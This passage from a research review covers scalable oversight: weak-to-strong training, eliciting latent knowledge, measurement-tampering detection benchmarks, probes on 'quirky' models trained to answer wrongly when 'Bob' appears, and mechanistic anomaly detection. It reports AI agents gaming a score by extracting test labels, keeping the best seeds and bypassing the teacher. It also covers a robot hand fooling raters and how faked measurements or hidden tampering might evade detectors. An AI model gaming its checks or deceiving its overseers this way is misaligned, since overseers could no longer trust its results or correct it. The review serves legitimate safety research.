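The EM posterior method uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's prediction with the teacher's label. Suppose the student initially gives reply A an 80% chance of being better (odds of 4 to 1), and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, the odds for A fall to 4 × (0.4/0.6) = 2.67, or 73%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, they fall to 0.44, or 31%. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features such as its confidence and whether the two models agree. It then trains the student on the combined probabilities and repeats the process using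 the trained student's predictions.

### Transfer, and an attempt on a production model

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on checking mathematics answers and computer code. They could adjust settings but not redesign the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human-tuned score. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method depended heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code. The 0.94 is better evidence of the best method's usefulness than the original 0.97, because the agents hadn't developed the method on the mathematics data.

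The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies were more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM posterior, which had scored 0.78, so the result doesn't show how the agents' best method would have done. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method.

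They attribute the failure to the model's initial preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose A or B in a single word, and suggest that letting it reason first might have worked better, which is plausible but untested. So far, the high PGR comes from only one pair of small models.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

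- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were more often right.
- Some trained many copies with different seeds, kept the one that scored best on the test and used it to train the next generation.
- Some extracted the test labels. They changed one prediction, submitted the results again and checked whether the PGR rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
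- On code, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked, bypassing both teacher and student.

Reporting only the best of several random seeds can greatly inflate a method's score. If a method's true PGR is 0.50 and its scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 20 runs will average about 0.69.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions worked only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on different data didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because some of the patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also held in the shifted test sets. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers recommend testing any method found this way on entirely new datasets.

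### Are a small model's mistakes like a person's?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a small model's mistakes may be easier for a student to overcome than a person's. Training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones, so a student that can predict its supervisor's errors tends to learn them. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing. The students in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting a small language model, which may have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR).

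They raise a related concern that answers to many of the test questions probably appeared in the student's pre-training data in some form, which would make them easier to draw out than knowledge no person has written down. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, because its students had learned from images without category labels, but it doesn't address the concern about human mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss could help even when they made a supervisor's errors easy to imitate. But the loss relies on the student giving more weight to the truth than to what the supervisor would say. The agents' swap test has the same weakness, since a model can choose "the reply that a person would prefer" as consistently as "the better reply". For chat replies, the experiments can barely detect the difference between these two standards. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling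 test, the "correct" labels were human preferences, so a student that copied human misjudgements perfectly would have received full marks.

Another approach is to improve the supervision. Ansh, a researcher writing on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests having a model criticise two replies before a person chooses between them, and training only on choices the person is confident about. This should remove some mistakes, though not those that people make confidently. Ansh also suggests training on subjects that are as hard as the one of interest but easier to check, perhaps cryptography in place of AI safety research. Those labels can be trusted, but the skill may not carry over to the subject of interest. A model that was deliberately deceiving its overseers could also behave well on the subjects it knew they could check.

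The objection makes PGR a poor guide to how well human supervision would work, though it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that students can outperform weak teachers. Burns and colleagues propose more direct tests, such as having people label questions outside their expertise, or having eight-year-olds supervise a strong model. The supervisor's errors would then be human, and experts could score the student.

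## When the measurement stops tracking the outcome

In 2017, Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt in each pair, and training rewarded the movements they preferred. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't.

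Here the system's own actions produced the misleading inputs, whereas brown rocks appear in a robot's far range by accident. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, so it can push a system towards the cases where appearance and outcome differ.

A successful measurement becomes weaker evidence of a good outcome as tasks get harder, even if cheating gets no easier. Suppose a system is choosing a plan for guarding a diamond, and a camera is used to check that the diamond is still there. If 10,000 of the available plans would keep the diamond safe and 10 would only fool the camera, about 0.1% of the plans that look successful are fakes. If only 10 plans would keep it safe and the number that would fool the camera is still 10, half are fakes.

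### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

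A plan too complicated for people to follow might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that the video will still show a diamond, the predictor presumably has to infer that the picture will be there. Its internal computations then contain this fact, which people need but can't see in the video. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report such facts.

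The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two reporters would fit every label. The *direct translator* gives the answer the predictor has computed, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

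| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, nobody touches the diamond | in the vault | yes | yes |
| Simple plan, a thief takes it in full view | gone | no | no |
| Simple plan, a thief puts up an obvious fake | gone | no | no |
| Complex plan, a thief puts up a perfect fake | gone | no | yes |

Only the first three cases have trusted labels. The reporters differ in the fourth, as the colour and shape rules differ on rocks.

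### Why training might favour the human simulator

Predictable mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, just as they can lead a strong student to imitate a weak supervisor. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, because the two reporters fit the labels equally well even when every label is right.

Training might still favour the human simulator if it is simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues describe both the predictor and the person as using a *Bayes net*, a set of variables linked by probabilities. A person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have one for what occupies each point in space, so the translator has to search those points for a diamond. If the predictor's variables are further from everyday objects, the translation gets longer, but imitating a person takes about the same amount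 of work. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could therefore be the simpler of the two.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice. The table lists their main proposals except learning the prior, which needs a longer explanation.

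| Proposal | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person tamper with the camera and label the result | The person knows about tricks that an observer would miss | A reporter that imitates a very thorough observer also fits these labels |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more | People can then label more complicated cases | Explaining what a predictor has learned may cost far more than training it |
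| Penalise complexity | The translator doesn't need a full model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
| Penalise computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating a person may be quick on the training questions |
| Penalise use of the predictor's later computations | The predictor works out that a theft has happened before it produces the video | What a person will believe may be clear even earlier |
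| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | The translator depends on how one predictor represents the world | The simulator can check for that predictor and give nonsense answers for any other |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | The simulator may learn to keep its answers consistent |

In the first proposal, suppose the vault's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The person tampering uses one, while an observer considers only three others and notices nothing. Labels from the person tampering therefore count against a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that checks all 100 would get every label right and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

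The fifth proposal fails if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond, and decides only afterwards whether to take it. After the tampering, the reporter can already predict that a person will believe the diamond is safe, so it can save time by answering "yes" without waiting to see whether the theft happens.

The fourth proposal is less clearly a failure, because Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions is hard enough to make translation the faster method. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

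### Detecting measurement tampering

Measurement tampering is a narrower problem, in which several measurements would show the outcome correctly if nobody interfered with them. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four collections of text to test methods for detecting it. Each collection has two parts:

- In the *trusted set*, every measurement matches the outcome.
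- In the *untrusted set*, the measurements sometimes look good when the outcome is bad, and the detector doesn't get to see the outcomes.

An untrusted example whose measurements are all good is a *real positive* if the outcome is also good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad. The AUC here is the chance that a detector scores a random real positive higher than a random fake positive.

The simplest collection consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a list containing a diamond. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. The protector's code has already fixed the shine reading and the printed description, so all three checks pass.

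| Collection | Outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | A fictional AI makes its target profit | What an auditor would find by three routes | Three methods beat the baselines |
| Text properties | A passage meets a stated condition | Three features of an edited version | Two methods beat the baselines |
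| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Whether it passes each test | No method beats the baselines |

### How the detectors work

Most of the methods first train a language model to predict the measurements, then train a linear probe on the model's activations. A probe trained only on the trusted set may learn to track the measurements instead of the outcome. On the stories, probes trained this way scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

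*Probing for evidence of tampering* uses untrusted examples in which the measurements contradict each other. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty vault, someone may have interfered with the first. The probe learns to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that falsified every measurement. This method did best when Daniels and colleagues later compared it with ACE.

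Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close their methods came to a probe trained on correct labels. In their results, they write that the methods fell well short of this probe on both the diamond programs and the stories, but in their discussion they write that the methods almost matched it on both. When they summarise each collection, they write that four methods came close on the diamond programs, but that even the best method was far from perfect on the stories.

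*Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from all untrusted positives, real and fake. It works if fake positives look less like the trusted examples than real positives do.

A third method, *probing after concept erasure*, removes the model's information about whether the measurements look good and then trains a probe on the trusted set. Let d be the average activation when all the untrusted measurements are good, minus the average when at least one is bad. If n is d scaled to length 1, the method replaces each activation z with

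z − (z · n)n.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first showing whether the measurements are good and the second whether the outcome is good. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, −1) and a plain failure is (−1, −1). If a fifth of the untrusted positives are fake, d is (2, 1.6). After the subtraction, only the position along a line at right angles to d remains. Real positives are at 0.16 on that line, failures at −0.16 and fake positives at −1.41. A probe that learns from the trusted set to score real positives above failures will therefore score fake positives below both.

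With no fake positives, d would be (2, 2), and the subtraction would put real positives and failures at the same point, so the probe couldn't learn to tell them apart. This may help explain why Roger and colleagues found that the method did best when fake positives were common.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* still trains the model to predict each measurement, but leaves out untrusted failures when training it to predict whether all the measurements will be good. Roger and colleagues hoped this would make the model base that second prediction on the outcome rather than on signs of tampering. It was one of the four methods that worked on the diamond programs, but it did poorly on the stories.

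### What tampering adds to weak supervision

In ordinary weak supervision, a supervisor may misunderstand a hard question. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up essay by the same team, argues that tampering should be easier to handle because the measurements are sufficient unless someone interferes with them. It also points to two patterns a detector might use. First, failed tampering may leave contradictory measurements, while a plan that fails without tampering usually makes them all bad. Second, measurements may agree for different reasons. If three cameras show a diamond because there is one, their agreement has a single cause, while a thief has to fake all three images.

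The function-correctness collection lacks the first pattern. A program with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others, so contradictory results are poor evidence of tampering. Predicting whether a program would pass all its tests was also hard, with an AUC of only 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the diamond measurements. Either problem could explain why no method worked.

A skilled tamperer might leave too few failures to learn from. A thief with a 90% chance of fooling each of three cameras fools all three 73% of the time and only some of them 27% of the time, which leaves contradictory recordings. With a 99.9% chance on each camera, contradictory recordings appear only 0.3% of the time. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a model to produce them in a safe setting. ACE avoids the problem because it doesn't need such examples.

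Commenters on the essay argued that if developers penalise an AI system whenever the detector finds tampering, training may teach the system to hide it. One reply was that the detector would examine the system's internal computations, where tampering might remain recognisable. Roger and colleagues did not test this, because they used fixed examples in which nothing had adapted to escape detection. The essay also acknowledges that it has no precise definition of the structure that makes tampering detectable, so a developer can't be sure that a new problem has it.

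### Models that give wrong answers on purpose

A language model may give a wrong answer even though its activations contain the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe could recover the right answer. They trained eight language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, a model was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so for 23 + 45 it should accept 78 and reject 68. They trained a separate version of each model for each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models in total.

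Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The training labels left it unclear whether the probes should track the correct answer or what the model would say, because the two were the same with Alice in the prompt and differed only in the test.

The best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one recorded with "true" added after the question and one with "false". Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that tracked Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. It recovered about 75% of the gap between those two probes. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those used in training. The table gives results for some of the harder tests.

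| Questions | Probe tracking Bob's answers | Probe trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% |
| Is this subtraction correct? | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Is this city the regional capital? | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103% |

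The last figure looks alarming because it is a percentage of a small gap. The gap is four points, so falling 103% of it below the lower score means an AUC of about 0.85.

Probes on the model's middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while probes on the later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. Its AUC had to exceed 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin, so if the best layer had an AUC of 0.90, they used the first layer with at least 0.88. A developer can apply this rule without labels for hard or untruthful cases.

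Methods that found their direction without labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples but only 15% when trained on examples of every kind, even though it was supposed to benefit from data that people couldn't label.

The probes may have succeeded partly because Mallen and colleagues made only a small adjustment to each model's weights, which could have left its original knowledge easy to find. When they retrained all the weights, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models after the smaller adjustment. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules rather than the beliefs of a person looking at misleading evidence, so the study doesn't directly test whether a probe would avoid becoming a human simulator.

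The February 2026 stress test by Canavan and colleagues is less encouraging, because probes meant to track factual correctness often tracked political leaning. Their models dated from 2024, and Mallen and colleagues used older ones with at most 12 billion parameters, so neither study shows how well probes would work on the strongest models of 2026.

### Asking whether a prediction has the usual cause

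*Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to find out whether a model has produced a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. ARC made this its main approach to eliciting latent knowledge in 2022. In the vault, it would work like this:

1. Collect cases in which the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computations, of why it predicts a diamond in those cases.
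3. When the predictor predicts a diamond for a new plan, check whether the same explanation covers that prediction.
4. If it doesn't, reject the plan or investigate it.

Ordinary anomaly detection tests whether the input is unusual. It might flag a vault at dusk even though the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. It would miss a perfectly faked camera image, even though the predictor would have based its prediction on the thief's actions.

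Two different mechanisms can produce the same output, as a simple example from arithmetic shows. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A program could use this as a test for primes, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every x. A slightly different test can quickly identify such numbers as non-prime. ARC hopes there is always an efficient way to tell apart two clearly different mechanisms that produce the same output, but it has no proof.

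Mallen and colleagues tried a much simpler version on their quirky models. They recorded the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a Gaussian to them and flagged new cases by their Mahalanobis distance from it, as Stanley did with road colours. Without using any examples of Bob's behaviour, the detector distinguished his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of about 0.95.

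The detector's AUC may overstate how well it detects wrong answers. On questions about who wrote a book, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, but the detector still had an AUC of 0.88 with the best probing method. Some of that signal probably came from the change of name.

### Objections to the usual-cause test

The full proposal depends on a definition of "explanation" that doesn't yet exist. The definition can't require a complete proof, because nobody expects to prove how a large network behaves. Even with a good definition, finding the explanation might take too much computation.

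An explanation might also be too broad. If it amounts to "the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond", it covers the fake too. ARC proposes considering every explanation that accounts for the trusted cases and raising an alarm if any of them fails to cover the new one. A narrower explanation involving light reflected from a real diamond would not cover the fake, so it would trigger the alarm.

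But that rule can cause false alarms. Suppose an explanation only has to account for 99% of the trusted cases, and those cases have 200 ordinary causes, each responsible for 0.5%. An explanation that leaves out any one cause still accounts for 99.5%. So for every ordinary case, some acceptable explanation omits its cause, and the detector flags them all. Requiring explanations to cover more of the trusted cases would fix this, but rare tampering in those cases could then become part of the "usual" explanation.

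People also often want AI systems to do something new. A cancer drug that works in a new way wouldn't cure patients for the usual reason, so the detector should check whether the patient *appears healthy* for the usual reason, which is that the patient is healthy. This separates an unusual treatment from a faked test result, but the designers have to know which part of the process should stay the same. That is harder for a project with no familiar equivalent, such as a structure built around a star.

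### Learning the prior

Instead of trusting a network's generalisation from near inputs to far ones, designers could have people make the generalisation. The difficulty is that the near data may contain far too many examples for a person to study. *Learning the prior*, also called imitative generalisation, has a computer search for background notes that summarise them:

1. People judge how plausible different sets of notes are.
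2. People use the notes to predict labels for near inputs, and a model learns to imitate both kinds of judgement.
3. The computer searches for plausible notes that lead to good predictions.
4. People use the best notes to label a random sample of far inputs.
5. A second model trains on those labels and labels the remaining far inputs.

For notes Z, near inputs x and trusted labels y, the search maximises

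log Prior(Z) + sum of log P(y | x, Z),

where Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the notes and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person using them would give the correct label.

In the robot example, flat ground might be passable according to one set of notes, and brown ground according to another. Both predict the near labels equally well. If people give the first a prior probability of 10% and the second 0.1%, the first scores higher by ln(100), or about 4.6, and the search chooses it. Enough evidence could still reverse that choice. If the second set gave each near label a probability of 90% and the first gave it 50%, each label would add about 0.59 to the second set's relative score, so eight labels would outweigh the 4.6.

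This addresses the main weakness of near labels, because people use their knowledge of the world to choose between rules that fit those labels equally well. The second model also trains on a random sample of the inputs it will have to label, so it doesn't have to generalise from near inputs to far ones. But the far labels are only as good as the notes and people's use of them, and people can find a false rule plausible. Supporters reply that people can always adopt a better source of judgement if they recognise one.

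Useful notes might also run to trillions of words. Two suggestions are to have another model store the notes and show people only the parts they need, or to use a neural network with written labels explaining its parts. With the labelled network, a person would have to check that a part labelled "dog detector" doesn't detect snow instead. Searching for either the notes or the labelled network could take much more computation than training an ordinary network.

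Christiano and colleagues considered learning the prior, which searches for notes that help people make predictions, as a way to elicit latent knowledge. They found a counterexample that holds even if the search works perfectly. The best notes for predicting the camera's video might describe the world without any concept that corresponds to a diamond. People could use those notes to predict the video accurately and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault.

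Even with good labels, training on a random sample can miss rare failures. Suppose a model trains on N answers, then gives 10N more, and each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous. There is a 90% chance that no disastrous answer appears during training and a 63% chance that at least one appears afterwards. Learning the prior can supply labels for recognising disastrous answers, but developers would still have to search for the inputs that cause them.
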